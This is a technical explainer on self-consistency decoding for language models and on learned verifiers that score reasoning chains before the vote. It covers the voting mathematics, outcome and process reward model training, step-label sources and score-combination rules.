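# Learned verifiers in self-consistency decoding: scoring and rejecting reasoning chains before the vote

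## Sampling many reasoning chains and voting on the answer

Self-consistency is a method for getting more reliable answers from a large language model. A program collects many attempts at the same question and returns the most common final answer. This needs no extra training or second model, but counting the answers doesn't measure the quality of the reasoning behind them. A learned verifier is a separate model, trained on examples of right and wrong attempts, that scores each attempt. The program can then drop weak attempts, or give them less weight, before it counts the votes.

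### From one chain to many

Each attempt is a *chain*, a piece of step-by-step reasoning that ends in a final answer, and the model that writes it is the *generator*. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) showed how much chains help by putting eight worked examples, with the intermediate steps written out, before each new question. With that prompt alone, Google's PaLM-540B set a new best score on GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school word problems, beating a fine-tuned GPT-3 that had a verifier. Developers train newer reasoning models to write long chains without examples in the prompt.

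A generator writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each position it computes a score $z_i$ for every token in its vocabulary, and the decoding program turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

The number $T$ is the temperature. If the only two possible tokens have probabilities 0.8 and 0.2 at $T = 1$, the probabilities become 0.94 and 0.06 at $T = 0.5$, and 0.67 and 0.33 at $T = 2$. A higher temperature moves probability towards rarer tokens, and *Revisiting Test-Time Scaling* (2025) describes this as the usual way to get varied candidates. As $T$ approaches zero, the top token takes all the probability and the program writes the same chain on every run, which is called greedy decoding. Above zero, the program draws tokens at random. Each token depends on the earlier ones, so a single different word near the start can lead to a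 different chain of reasoning.

In *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) turned this variation into a method. In one of their examples, a cyclist on a 60-mile trip stops after 20 miles and again 15 miles before the end, and the task is to find the distance between the stops. With greedy decoding, PaLM-540B subtracted 20 from 60 and gave the wrong answer, 40. In one sampled chain, it subtracted both 20 and 15 from 60 and got 25. In another, it placed the second stop at mile 45, subtracted 20, and also got 25.

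The program then has to extract the answers. Wang and colleagues prompted the generator to close with the words "The answer is", and for arithmetic their parser took the first number after that phrase. If $a_i$ is the answer of chain $i$ and there are $N$ chains, the method returns

$$\hat{a} = \arg\max_a \sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}[a_i = a]$$

The bracketed term equals 1 when chain $i$ ends in answer $a$ and 0 otherwise, so the sum is the number of votes for $a$. In this plain voting, every chain's vote counts equally. A chain with no readable answer is usually left out of the count, and the parser must treat 0.5 and 1/2 as the same answer. The method needs answers that a program can compare, so it suits arithmetic and multiple-choice questions far better than essays.

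Wang and colleagues raised PaLM-540B's accuracy on GSM8K from 56.5% under greedy decoding to 74.4% by sampling 40 chains per question at a temperature of 0.7 and voting on the answer. The weaker UL2-20B rose only from 4.1% to 7.3%, because voting cannot do much for a generator whose most common answer is usually wrong. Accuracy tended to level off early as chains were added, and Wang and colleagues suggest starting with 5 or 10 when compute is limited.

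### What the vote estimates

A generator can usually reach the same answer by a great many chains. The total probability that it gives answer $a$ to question $x$ is the sum over all of them:

$$P(a \mid x) = \sum_{r} P(r, a \mid x)$$

Here $r$ runs over every piece of reasoning the generator could write. Summing over $r$, called *marginalising*, removes the reasoning and leaves a probability for the answer alone. There are far too many possible chains to compute this sum directly, but sampling can estimate it. A sampled chain ends in answer $a$ with probability exactly $P(a \mid x)$, so the share of sampled chains that end in $a$ estimates that probability, and the estimate improves as $N$ grows.

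The answer chosen by voting can differ from the answer of the most probable chain. Suppose a generator's most probable chain has probability 0.10 and ends in 40, while thirty other chains have probability 0.01 each and all end in 25. Picking the most probable chain gives 40, but the chains ending in 25 have a total probability of 0.30, so 25 wins the vote.

Wu, Sun and colleagues (2024) proved in *Inference Scaling Laws* that, as the number of chains grows, the accuracy of voting on a set of problems converges to a fixed limit. This limit is the share of problems for which the correct answer has the highest probability, summed over reasoning chains. The expected shortfall from the limit shrinks exponentially in the number of chains. More sampling reduces random error in the vote but does not change the generator's distribution of answers.

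The usual name, "majority vote", is slightly misleading because the winning answer doesn't need a majority. Suppose ten chains on the cycling question split as follows.

| Answer | Votes out of 10 |
|---|---|
| 25 (correct) | 4 |
| 40 | 3 |
| 45 | 2 |
| 5 | 1 |

If six of ten sampled chains are wrong, the vote can still pick the right answer, because the wrong chains may disagree with one another. Wang and colleagues based the method on the hope that correct reasoning, however varied, should agree on the final answer more often than incorrect reasoning does.

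How many chains the vote needs depends on the lead of the top answer over the runner-up. *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations* (2026) gives a bound. If $m$ different answers are possible and the most probable one leads the next by a margin $\gamma$, then $N$ chains return it with probability at least

$$1 - (m-1)\,e^{-N\gamma^2/2}$$

If the shares in the table are the true probabilities, then $m = 4$ and $\gamma = 0.1$, and the bound guarantees 95% reliability at about 820 chains. With a margin of 0.3, 91 chains are enough. The bound is loose, and a normal approximation gives a requirement closer to 190 chains for the first case. Even so, the number of chains needed does grow with the inverse square of the margin, so close votes need many chains. At 40 chains, the correct answer in the table would win only about three times in four.

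### Two ways to lose the vote

The vote can fail because no chain reaches the correct answer. If each chain reaches it with probability $p$, all $N$ chains miss it with probability $(1-p)^N$. For $p = 0.01$ and 40 chains, this is about 67%. More chains help in principle, but *On the Role of Temperature Sampling in Test-Time Scaling* (2025) found that some hard questions stayed unsolved no matter how many chains were drawn in its experiments. The models solved different questions at different temperatures. Spreading the chains over several temperatures added 7.3 points over sampling at a single temperature, averaged over four small Qwen3 models and five benchmarks.

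The vote can also fail even when some chains reach the correct answer, if a wrong answer is more common. *Extending Test-Time Scaling* (2025) proves that if a wrong answer is more probable than the correct one, the chance that the vote returns the correct answer goes to zero as the number of chains grows. For example, if a generator gives the correct answer 30% of the time and one particular wrong answer 40% of the time, a vote over a thousand chains will almost never be right.

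Voting can make a correct answer less likely on hard questions. Bahuguna (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, tested two small models on the 198 graduate-level science questions of GPQA Diamond. Voting lowered the chance of a correct answer on 56.6% of the questions for a Qwen model and on 65.7% for a Llama model. These percentages count questions, so they don't show whether average accuracy fell. If 20% of chains reach the correct answer and it loses the vote, accuracy on that question falls by 20 points, but if the correct answer wins with 45% of chains, accuracy rises by 55 points. *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency* (2026) sorted questions by difficulty and found that voting did harm on the hardest ones. On the hardest group of GPQA questions for GPT-4.1 mini, single chains were right about 5% of the time, and voting lowered that by about 5 points,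 to nearly zero.

Choosing better among the chains can correct a wrong vote only if at least one chain has the right answer. Ma and Zhang (2026), in *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?*, measured how often this was the case for three open reasoning models on 150 recent contest problems, with 16 chains per problem. The vote was right in 78.4% of cases, and the correct answer appeared in at least one chain in 87.7%. When the vote was wrong, the correct answer was present only 43% of the time (95% confidence interval 32% to 56%). For these models, probably more than half of the wrong votes cannot be fixed by any method that picks from the existing chains.

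### When wrong chains agree

Whether a minority of correct chains can win depends on how the wrong ones spread out. *Error concentration* is the tendency of wrong chains to land on the same wrong answer. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, measures it with a collision index. For one problem with $n$ wrong chains, of which $n_a$ give the wrong answer $a$, the index is

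$$C = \sum_a \frac{n_a(n_a-1)}{n(n-1)}$$

This is the probability that two wrong chains, picked at random from the sample, give the same answer. It equals 0 when every wrong chain gives a different answer and 1 when they all give the same answer.

When three of eight chains are correct, the vote depends on how the five wrong answers split. If they split 2, 1, 1, 1, the index is $(2 \times 1)/(5 \times 4) = 0.1$, and the correct answer wins by three votes to two. If they split 4 and 1, the index is $(4 \times 3)/(5 \times 4) = 0.6$, and the wrong answer wins by four votes to three. The generator is equally accurate in both cases, but its errors agree more often in the second.

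The extreme case is what Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, call a self-consistent error. They draw 15 samples alongside the greedy answer and apply the label when all 16 give the same wrong answer. A vote over these answers is unanimous, so the vote count can't reveal the error.

Reasoning training might make this better or worse, and comparing different models cannot show which, because they also differ in training data and size. Althoubi avoided this problem by using Qwen3, an open model family whose reasoning mode can be turned on or off without changing the weights. Althoubi tested the 8-billion and 32-billion-parameter versions on five benchmarks, sampling eight chains per problem at a temperature of 0.6. MATH-500, AIME and AMC consist of open-ended mathematics problems, while GPQA Diamond and MMLU-Pro are multiple choice.

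In all ten comparisons, Althoubi found that wrong answers matched each other more often when reasoning was turned on. The table shows the collision index and the share of problems on which fewer than half of the chains were correct.

| Benchmark and model size | Collision index, reasoning on | Collision index, reasoning off | Under half correct, reasoning on | Under half correct, reasoning off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
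| MATH-500, 8B | 0.509 | 0.379 | 3.4% | 11.4% |
| MATH-500, 32B | 0.487 | 0.297 | 3.0% | 11.8% |
| AIME, 8B | 0.263 | 0.141 | 17.0% | 79.8% |
| AIME, 32B | 0.193 | 0.096 | 13.9% | 78.7% |
| AMC, 8B | 0.253 | 0.218 | 6.0% | 30.5% |
| AMC, 32B | 0.594 | 0.163 | 4.8% | 31.4% |
| GPQA Diamond, 8B | 0.771 | 0.650 | 33.9% | 47.0% |
| GPQA Diamond, 32B | 0.744 | 0.609 | 27.3% | 38.8% |
| MMLU-Pro, 8B | 0.748 | 0.601 | 15.0% | 21.4% |
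| MMLU-Pro, 32B | 0.771 | 0.590 | 11.4% | 18.6% |

The index can be computed only for problems where a model gives at least two wrong answers. On MATH-500, the 8B model had 25 such problems with reasoning on and 117 with it off. The index might therefore be higher with reasoning on only because the remaining problems are harder and have more tempting wrong answers. To check this, Althoubi repeated the comparison on problems that both modes got wrong at least twice. One of the ten comparisons had too few problems left, and in the other nine the index was again higher with reasoning on. A habit of favouring option A, for example, cannot easily explain the multiple-choice results either, since the weights and the options were the same in both modes. The individual estimates are noisy, and four of the ten original differences have confidence intervals that include zero, so the case rests on the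 consistent direction of the differences.

On its own, this would make voting less effective for reasoning models, but reasoning also makes errors rarer. When most chains are correct, the correct answer wins almost regardless of how the errors are distributed, so the distribution matters mainly on problems where fewer than half of the chains are correct. Averaged over the ten comparisons, reasoning cut the share of such problems from 36.9% to 13.6%. These figures slightly overstate the share of problems a vote can decide, because they include problems with no correct chain.

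The two effects roughly cancel. On MATH-500, the study compared four reasoning models with four models that had reasoning turned off or had no reasoning mode. Going from one chain to eight added 1.1 points for the reasoning models and 3.5 for the others, but the reasoning models had less room to improve, and both groups closed a quarter of their distance to a perfect score. So reasoning models leave fewer problems where a vote can go wrong, and on those problems a wrong answer is more likely to be repeated across chains.

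### The gap between coverage and the vote

*Coverage* is the probability that at least one of the $N$ chains has the correct answer, or, over a benchmark, the share of problems for which this happens. It is the score of a perfect selector, one that finds a correct chain whenever there is one. Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, estimate it by drawing a large pool of chains once. If $c$ of the $N$ chains in the pool are correct, the chance that a random subset of $k$ contains at least one correct chain is

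$$1 - \binom{N-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{N}{k}$$

If two of ten sampled chains are correct, a random subset of five contains at least one correct chain 78% of the time. Researchers often call this probability pass@k, where $k$ is the size of the subset. *When Does Reasoning Help Entity Disambiguation?* (2026) subtracts the accuracy of a vote over $k$ chains from pass@k and treats the difference as the room for improvement over plain self-consistency.

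A small generator can produce a correct chain for far more problems than selection methods answer correctly. Brown and colleagues drew 10,000 chains from Llama-3-8B-Instruct for each of 128 problems from MATH, a benchmark of competition mathematics. Coverage, the share of problems with at least one correct chain, rose from 82.9% at 100 chains to 98.44% at 10,000. They chose final answers by plain voting and by two methods that used a reward model, a model trained to score responses. Over the same range, the method that improved most went only from 40.50% to 41.41%. Iyengar (2026) reanalysed the released chains in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* and put plain voting near 43% when coverage reached 98%.

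A single chain from this generator is right 27% of the time. If every problem were equally hard, ten chains would give a coverage of $1 - 0.73^{10}$, or about 96%. Iyengar measured 61%, because the generator almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems. Those problems account for much of the later growth in coverage. If one chain in a thousand solves a problem, about ten of 10,000 chains will be correct. Coverage is then nearly certain, but any wrong answer with eleven votes would beat the correct answer's ten.

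Coverage is a loose upper bound on the accuracy a verifier can achieve, because a chain can reach the right answer by bad reasoning. On a four-option question, pure guessing gives 99% coverage with 16 chains. This problem seems smaller for free-form arithmetic. Brown and colleagues checked by hand 105 chains that had reached the correct answer on GSM8K, and over 90% of them reasoned soundly. That is encouraging for training verifiers, since it means that correct chains usually contain sound reasoning that a verifier could learn to recognise.

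The 55-point gap also comes from a small 2024 model. Loo (2025), in *Self-Consistency Is Losing Its Edge*, found that Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 98% of MATH-500 problems with one chain and 99.6% with 15, when a second model picked the most consistent answer instead of counting votes. Ku (2026), in *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, also found that taking several samples had no meaningful effect on the American law school admission test, where the strongest models already scored 97% or more on 1,037 questions. Strong generators have hardly anything to gain from better selection on old benchmarks. The gap was about nine points on the newer contest problems used by Ma and Zhang, which is probably a fairer guide for recent open models.

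Giving more weight to chains that the generator rates as more likely did not close the gap when Wang and colleagues tried it with PaLM-540B on GSM8K. Weighting each vote by the chain's length-adjusted probability gave 74.1%, against 74.4% for equal votes. The adjusted probabilities were nearly the same for all chains, right or wrong, and Wang and colleagues suggest that this is why earlier researchers had trained separate models to rank solutions. Althoubi tried weighting votes by other signs of the generator's confidence and also found no significant gain.

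A verifier scores each chain, and the score can reflect the reasoning as well as the final answer. If correct chains tend to score higher, using the scores in the vote can let a less common correct answer beat a popular wrong one. The vote can still only select an answer that the generator produced, so accuracy can't exceed coverage, the share of problems for which at least one sampled chain reaches the correct answer.

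## How a verifier is trained

A verifier learns from labeled reasoning chains, and the source of the labels affects what its scores mean. The easiest way to label a chain is to compare its final answer with a known correct answer. A model trained on these labels is an *outcome verifier*, or outcome reward model (ORM). A *process verifier*, or process reward model (PRM), learns from a label on each step. Step labels carry more information but take more work to collect, and some of the easier ways to produce them measure something other than whether the step is correct.

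### Learning from final answers

Most later work adapts a procedure that Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, developed at OpenAI with GPT-3 models of 6 billion and 175 billion parameters. They introduced the GSM8K benchmark in the same paper, with about 7,500 training problems and 1,000 test problems. The training has three stages:

1. Fine-tune a pretrained model on human-written solutions for two epochs, meaning two passes through the training problems. This model is the generator.
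2. Sample 100 chains per training problem from the generator at a temperature of 0.7. Label a chain 1 if its final answer is correct and 0 if not. This gives about 750,000 labelled chains.
3. Train a separate model, the verifier, on these chains for one epoch.

For a new problem, the generator writes 100 chains and the program returns the answer from the highest-scoring chain. This is *best-of-N* selection, and it involves no vote.

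Two epochs is a short training run for the generator. When Cobbe and colleagues trained a 6B model for 100 epochs, the accuracy of a single greedy chain kept rising, but coverage with 100 chains peaked within the first few epochs and then fell. Repeated training on the same solutions makes the model overconfident and its chains too similar. The verifier then has less variety to learn from and fewer correct chains to choose from on new problems. With separate models, the generator can stop training early while the verifier continues.

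The verifier starts from the generator's weights, which worked slightly better than starting from the original pretrained model. Cobbe and colleagues reserved one special token in its vocabulary, scaled and shifted the model's score for that token with two learned numbers, and used the result as the verifier's prediction. The other tokens remain available for predicting text, so the verifier can also be trained to write solutions. This extra training made it better at scoring them.

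The verifier makes a prediction after every token, and the target is the same throughout the chain. If $v_t$ is the prediction after token $t$ and $y$ is the chain's label, training minimises the average over all $L$ tokens of the chain:

$$\frac{1}{L}\sum_{t=1}^{L}(v_t - y)^2$$

Predicting the average label minimises squared error, so $v_t$ is ideally the share of chains with the same first $t$ tokens that reach the correct answer. At the last token, $v_t$ is the verifier's estimate for the complete chain.

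Cobbe and colleagues compared this design with a verifier that makes a single prediction at the end. The token-level verifier learned more slowly at first but ended up performing better and was still improving late in training, while the other soon began to overfit. They suggest that predicting throughout the chain encourages the model to judge the reasoning rather than memorise the correct answer to each training problem. However, the single-prediction verifier did about as well once they added dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training. Token-level prediction therefore seems to help mostly by reducing overfitting. They also think overfitting explains why verifiers gave no benefit when the training set was small.

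A large generator with a small verifier did much better than a small generator with a large verifier, partly because a larger generator writes more correct chains to choose from. More surprisingly, verification still worked well when the verifier was much smaller than the generator. A fine-tuned 6B model solved only about 21% of the test problems with a single chain, so a verifier of that size probably doesn't solve each problem itself. Cobbe and colleagues suspect that it often relies on fairly coarse signs of a bad solution. If so, what it learns may be specific to the generator whose chains it was trained on.

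### Right answers from wrong reasoning

Final-answer labels can give a chain with faulty reasoning a label of 1. In the cycling problem, where the stops are at miles 20 and 45 of a 60-mile trip, a chain might put the second stop at mile 60 − 15 = 55 and then calculate 55 − 20 = 25. Both calculations are wrong, but the errors cancel and the final answer is correct. On a four-option question, a random guess also gets a label of 1 a quarter of the time.

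In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman et al. (2023) tested how the choice of training labels affects verifiers on MATH. Human grading was too expensive, so they used a large process verifier to grade the steps instead. They then trained small verifiers on identical chains with one of three kinds of label: a label for each step, a label marking the whole chain correct only if every step passed, or a label based only on the final answer. The large verifier supplied the first two kinds. Verifiers trained on step labels did best, and those trained on the large verifier's whole-chain labels did noticeably better than those trained on final-answer labels. Lightman et al. caution that MATH may exaggerate the problem of lucky answers, where faulty reasoning reaches the correct answer.

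Step labels have the advantage in this experiment because they show where the error is. Better grading can't explain it, since the same large verifier graded both the steps and the chains. A label of 0 on a twenty-step chain doesn't locate the mistake, so the verifier being trained has to infer the location by comparing many chains. On hard problems most chains contain an error somewhere, so another 0 adds little information.

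### Step labels from people

Lightman and colleagues also collected step labels from people. Their dataset, PRM800K, has about 800,000 labels on 75,000 chains for 12,000 MATH problems. The chains came from a generator based on GPT-4, which the researchers had trained to write one step per line so that a program could separate the steps. They kept 500 MATH problems out of the training data for testing, and these became the MATH-500 benchmark.

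The labellers marked a step positive if it was correct and moved the solution forward, and negative if it was wrong or unreasonable. They marked unclear cases neutral, such as a valid step that made no progress. They could see the correct final answer but not a worked solution, because seeing one might have biased them towards one method. In nearly all the data, they stopped at the first negative step. Finding the first mistake takes about as much work as deciding whether the whole chain is right, and later steps are hard to judge once they build on an error. The label therefore measures whether a step is right given that all the earlier steps were acceptable.

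The researchers chose *convincing wrong-answer* chains, which had a wrong final answer but a high score from the best process verifier so far. Each such chain must contain at least one mistake that the verifier missed. They chose these chains instead of random ones because obvious errors would have taught the verifier little. They collected most of the data in ten rounds and retrained the verifier between rounds. In this main phase, only 13% of the chains ended in the correct answer, but 74% of the labelled steps were correct.

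In a smaller simulation with the large verifier as labeller, choosing mostly convincing wrong chains was about 2.6 times as data-efficient as choosing at random. Retraining the selecting model between rounds didn't improve on this, and was unstable for reasons Lightman and colleagues could not find. The selection also made the data unsuitable for training an outcome verifier, because so few of the chains were correct, so they trained their outcome verifier on a separate random sample of 100 chains per problem.

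### Step labels from matching results

In *Making Large Language Models Better Reasoners with Step-Aware Verifier*, Li, Lin and colleagues (2022) label steps without human graders, as part of a method called DiVeRSe. They sample several chains for a question and sort them by whether the final answer is right. In a chain with the wrong answer, a step counts as correct if its intermediate result also appears in some chain with the right answer. The first step without a match counts as wrong, and so does every step after it. For example, if the correct chains for a problem calculate 7, then 9, then 18, and a wrong chain calculates 7, 9 and 8, its first two steps are labeled correct and its third is labeled wrong. When the steps are sentences rather than calculations, a separate language model checks whether two steps mean the same thing.

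This label measures whether a step has appeared in a correct chain. A sound but unusual step is labeled wrong if no correct chain in the sample used it. The label can also miss a mistake. In the cycling problem, a correct chain may calculate 60 − 20 = 40 and then 40 − 15 = 25. A wrong chain that stops too soon, at 40, would then have no step labeled wrong, because its only result matches one in the correct chain.

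DiVeRSe uses the step labels as a supplement to the final-answer label. The training loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_0 + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_1$$

where $\mathcal{L}_0$ is the error in predicting the whole chain's label, $\mathcal{L}_1$ is the error on the steps, and $\alpha$ is a weight of at most 0.3. The verifier is a fine-tuned DeBERTa-v3-large, a text-classification model far smaller than the GPT-3 models that wrote the chains. It needed only 1,000 training questions per task, and cutting these to 250 reduced accuracy on GSM8K by about two points. Adding step labels changed GSM8K accuracy by between −0.8 and +1.3 points, depending on the generator.

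### Step labels from continuations

Another automatic method cuts a chain off after a given step, has a model finish it several times, and counts how often it reaches the correct answer. Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, used this to build a process verifier without human step labels. For step $t$, the estimate is

$$c_t = \frac{\text{continuations from step } t \text{ that reach the correct answer}}{\text{all continuations from step } t}$$

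A *soft label* is $c_t$, the fraction of continuations that succeed. A *hard label* is 1 if any continuation succeeds and 0 if none does. If two of three continuations succeed, the soft label is 0.67 and the hard label is 1. Wang, Li and colleagues generated eight continuations per step and trained on hard labels.

These labels measure how likely the model that writes the continuations is to succeed from this point, not whether the step is right. Suppose a step contains an error that the model corrects 20% of the time. With eight continuations, the chance of at least one success is $1 - 0.8^8$, or 83%, so the faulty step usually gets a hard label of 1. On a very hard problem, the model may succeed only 5% of the time from a sound step. All eight continuations then fail with probability $0.95^8$, or 66%, so the sound step usually gets a 0.

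The method also takes a lot of computation, since every step of every chain needs its own continuations. *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (Luo, Liu et al., 2024) reduces this with a binary search for the first error. Luo and colleagues generate continuations from the middle of a wrong chain. If any reaches the correct answer, they look for the error in the second half, and otherwise in the first half. With 16 steps and eight continuations at each point tested, this takes about 32 continuations instead of 128. By also reusing old continuations as new chains to search, they collected 75 times as many labels with the same amount of computation. The search assumes that no continuation can reach the correct answer after a mistake, which is false for a model that corrects itself.

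Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) compared sources of labels in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*. They trained 7B process verifiers and tested them on ProcessBench, where a verifier must find the first wrong step in a chain or report that there is none. The F1 score combines accuracy on chains that contain an error with accuracy on chains that don't. The average covers four sets of problems, including the two shown.

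| Source of step labels | Training examples | F1, GSM8K | F1, OlympiadBench | F1, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continuations | 860,000 | 74.0 | 19.4 | 40.1 |
| A 72B language model as judge | 860,000 | 60.9 | 39.4 | 46.5 |
| People (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 68.2 | 50.7 | 56.5 |

The first two rows use the same chains, so the difference between them comes from the labels. Continuation labels were better on grade-school problems and much worse on olympiad problems, as expected if models often fail to finish hard problems even after correct first steps. The comparison with human labels doesn't isolate the effect of the labels, because PRM800K contains different chains. When the researchers used the same verifiers for best-of-8 selection, the ranking reversed, although the averages were within about a point of each other. This suggests that a verifier can be good at picking right answers without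 being good at finding wrong steps.

Zhang, Zheng and colleagues then kept only the chains for which the continuations and the judge agreed on where the first error was, about 40% of the total. A verifier trained on these chains did about as well on ProcessBench as one trained on all the judge's labels. *SCAN* (2025) instead treats continuation labels as noisy data and designs the training to account for the noise.

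The evidence on soft and hard labels is mixed. In Luo and colleagues' test, a verifier trained on soft labels classified 70.1% of steps correctly, compared with 63.3% for one trained on hard labels. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues found little difference on unfiltered data and a clear advantage for hard labels after filtering. The better choice may depend on how much noise remains after filtering.

### From step scores to a chain score

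To rank chains, a program has to combine the process verifier's step scores for each chain into a single number. It can multiply the scores, take the lowest, or take the last. The choice can change which chain ranks highest.

| Chain | Step scores | Product | Minimum | Last step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90, 0.80, 0.90 | **0.65** | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| B | 0.90 six times | 0.53 | **0.90** | 0.90 |
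| C | 0.95, 0.50, 0.97 | 0.46 | 0.50 | **0.97** |

Multiplying the step scores works well when labeling stops at the first mistake. Each score then estimates the chance that a step is right given that the earlier steps were, so the product estimates the chance that every step is right. However, longer chains tend to score lower. Chain B scores lower than chain A only because it has twice as many steps. Using the minimum step score instead avoids most of this length penalty, but a chain with one doubtful step can then score the same as a chain with five.

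Using the last score makes most sense when each score estimates the chance of eventually reaching the right answer, as with continuation labels. The last estimate already accounts for every step, so multiplying the scores would count the same doubt several times. Lightman and colleagues used the last score for their outcome verifier, which makes a prediction after every token.

Researchers don't follow this logic strictly. Wang, Li and colleagues took the minimum and Luo and colleagues the product, both with continuation labels. The choice may not matter much. With 1,860 chains per problem and neutral steps counted as positive, Lightman and colleagues' process verifier solved 78.2% of the test problems using the product and 77.6% using the minimum. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues found that in many process verifiers the lowest score often falls on the final step. When it does, the minimum equals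 the last score, and the process verifier works much like an outcome verifier.

### Verifiers that write out a check

The verifiers described so far read a chain and output only scores. A *generative verifier* first writes a check of the chain in words and then gives a verdict. In the version by Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Verifiers*, the input is still one question and one chain. The output is a written check followed by "Yes" or "No", and the score is the probability that the model gives to "Yes". Different checks can reach different verdicts, so the program samples $K$ of them and averages:

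$$s = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} p(\text{Yes} \mid \text{question, chain, check}_k)$$

Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues used 32 checks per chain, which is essentially self-consistency applied to the verifier.

In one example, Tim replaces a $60 cable package with a $10 streaming service and two others that normally cost $10 each, which he gets at 20% off. The reasoning chain calculates the discounted price of the pair as $8 instead of $16, so it gives his savings as $42 instead of $34. A verifier that only outputs a score gave this chain 0.999. The generative verifier recalculated the price of the pair, found the mistake and gave the chain an average score of 0.0015.

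The training data must contain written checks as well as labels. For GSM8K, Gemini 1.0 Pro wrote the checks, and the researchers kept those whose verdict matched the label. This filter is weak by itself, because a careless check gets a yes-or-no verdict right half the time by luck. The researchers therefore showed Gemini a solution with the correct answer while it wrote the checks, then removed that solution from the verifier's training examples. If the labels come from final answers, the filter still discards checks that rightly reject a chain that reached the correct answer through faulty reasoning.

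*StepWiser* (2025) extends the idea to single steps, with a judge that reasons in writing about each one. It bases the step labels on verified final answers and trains the judge with reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that meet a goal.

### Training without known answers

Final-answer, matching and continuation labels all require problems with known answers. Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025), in *ScalePRM*, trained process verifiers without known answers. A 14B Qwen2.5 model wrote eight chains for each of 8,000 mathematics problems, and a 32B Qwen3 model checked every chain 16 times. Each step's label was the majority verdict of the 16 checks. The researchers then picked one written check that matched the majority verdict on every step and used it as a training example. The verifier takes one question and one chain, and outputs a verdict on each step followed by an overall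 verdict.

On ProcessBench, this verifier had an F1 score of 67.5, compared with 63.9 when the labels came from a single check. It also slightly beat a verifier whose labeller had seen the correct answer (66.4). Rahman and colleagues explain that knowing the answer biases the labeller, which passes flawed steps when the final answer is right and rejects sound steps when the final answer is wrong. They also labelled 788 steps themselves without seeing the automatic labels. The majority verdicts matched their labels on 89% of steps, and single checks matched on 76%.

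Voting on labels has the same weakness as voting on answers. If most of the 16 checks miss the same error, the majority label is wrong and the verifier learns to miss that error too. Written explanations didn't help in this test either. A version that explained its verdict on each step scored 65.7.

### Reading all the chains together

A verifier that scores one chain at a time cannot use the fact that other chains reached the same answer by different routes. *Parallel Test-Time Scaling with Multi-Sequence Verifiers* (Kim, Jang and colleagues, 2026) describes a verifier that takes in all the chains for a question at once. Its input includes the generator's hidden states for each chain's answer, which are the internal vectors the generator computes as it writes those tokens. A small network with a single transformer layer compares these vectors within and across chains. The network also receives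 the share of chains that agree with each answer. It outputs a probability of being correct for each chain, and it is trained on groups of chains with final-answer labels.

When the chains are complete, this verifier averages its raw scores over all chains with the same answer before it converts them to probabilities. Two chains that reach the answer 25 therefore get the same score, even if only one of them reasons soundly. The method also needs the generator's internals, which companies that sell access to their models usually don't provide.

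Other models read the chains as text and write the final answer. *Learning to Reason Across Parallel Samples for LLM Reasoning* (Qi, Ye and colleagues, 2025) trained models of 0.5B to 3B parameters to do this with five chains per question, joined in random order. The training data need only questions, sampled chains and correct answers. Reinforcement learning gives a reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0.05 for a wrong answer in the right format, and 0 otherwise. Training seems essential, because a 7B model without this training did worse on average than plain voting when given the same kind of input, while the trained 0.5B model did better.

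Qi and colleagues instruct their model to identify a correct answer among the candidates. *The Majority is not always right* (2025) instead trains a model to correct and combine the reasoning in the chains, using a balanced mixture of easy and hard examples. This could recover useful work from chains with wrong answers. Voting and best-of-N discard that work, as *Consolidating Reasoning with Test-Time Training* (2026) points out. A model that writes its own answer can also be right when every chain is wrong, so coverage no longer limits its accuracy. However, it replaces the vote and gives no chain scores that a program could use to filter or weight votes.

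## Ways to combine verifier scores with votes

A verifier scores each chain, but the program must then combine the scored chains into one answer. Different rules can return different answers from the same chains, so the gain from a verifier depends partly on the rule.

### The basic rules

Let chain $i$ end in answer $a_i$ and have score $s_i$, usually the verifier's estimate of the probability that the chain is correct. Best-of-N takes the answer of the top-scored chain:

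$$\hat{a} = a_{i^*}, \qquad i^* = \arg\max_i s_i$$

Agreement between chains counts for nothing here, so one wrong chain with a very high score decides the result.

A filtered vote by rank keeps the $k$ chains with the highest scores and takes a plain vote among them. If $K$ is the set of those chains, the rule is

$$\hat{a} = \arg\max_a \sum_{i \in K} \mathbb{1}[a_i = a]$$

A verifier can also limit the vote to the $k$ highest-scoring of $N$ chains, which is best-of-N when $k = 1$ and plain voting when $k = N$. In 2021, Cobbe and colleagues tested values in between on GSM8K, using a GPT-3 generator and verifier with 6 billion parameters each. Letting only the top 3 to 5 chains vote worked best with 100 chains per problem, and letting about the top 30 vote worked best with 3,200. The best number of voters rose with the size of the pool, but the best share fell from 3–5% to about 1%. A larger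 pool contains more high-scoring chains, so more of them can vote without lowering the score needed to vote.

A filtered vote by threshold accepts every chain that scores at least $\tau$:

$$\hat{a} = \arg\max_a \sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}[a_i = a]\,\mathbb{1}[s_i \geq \tau]$$

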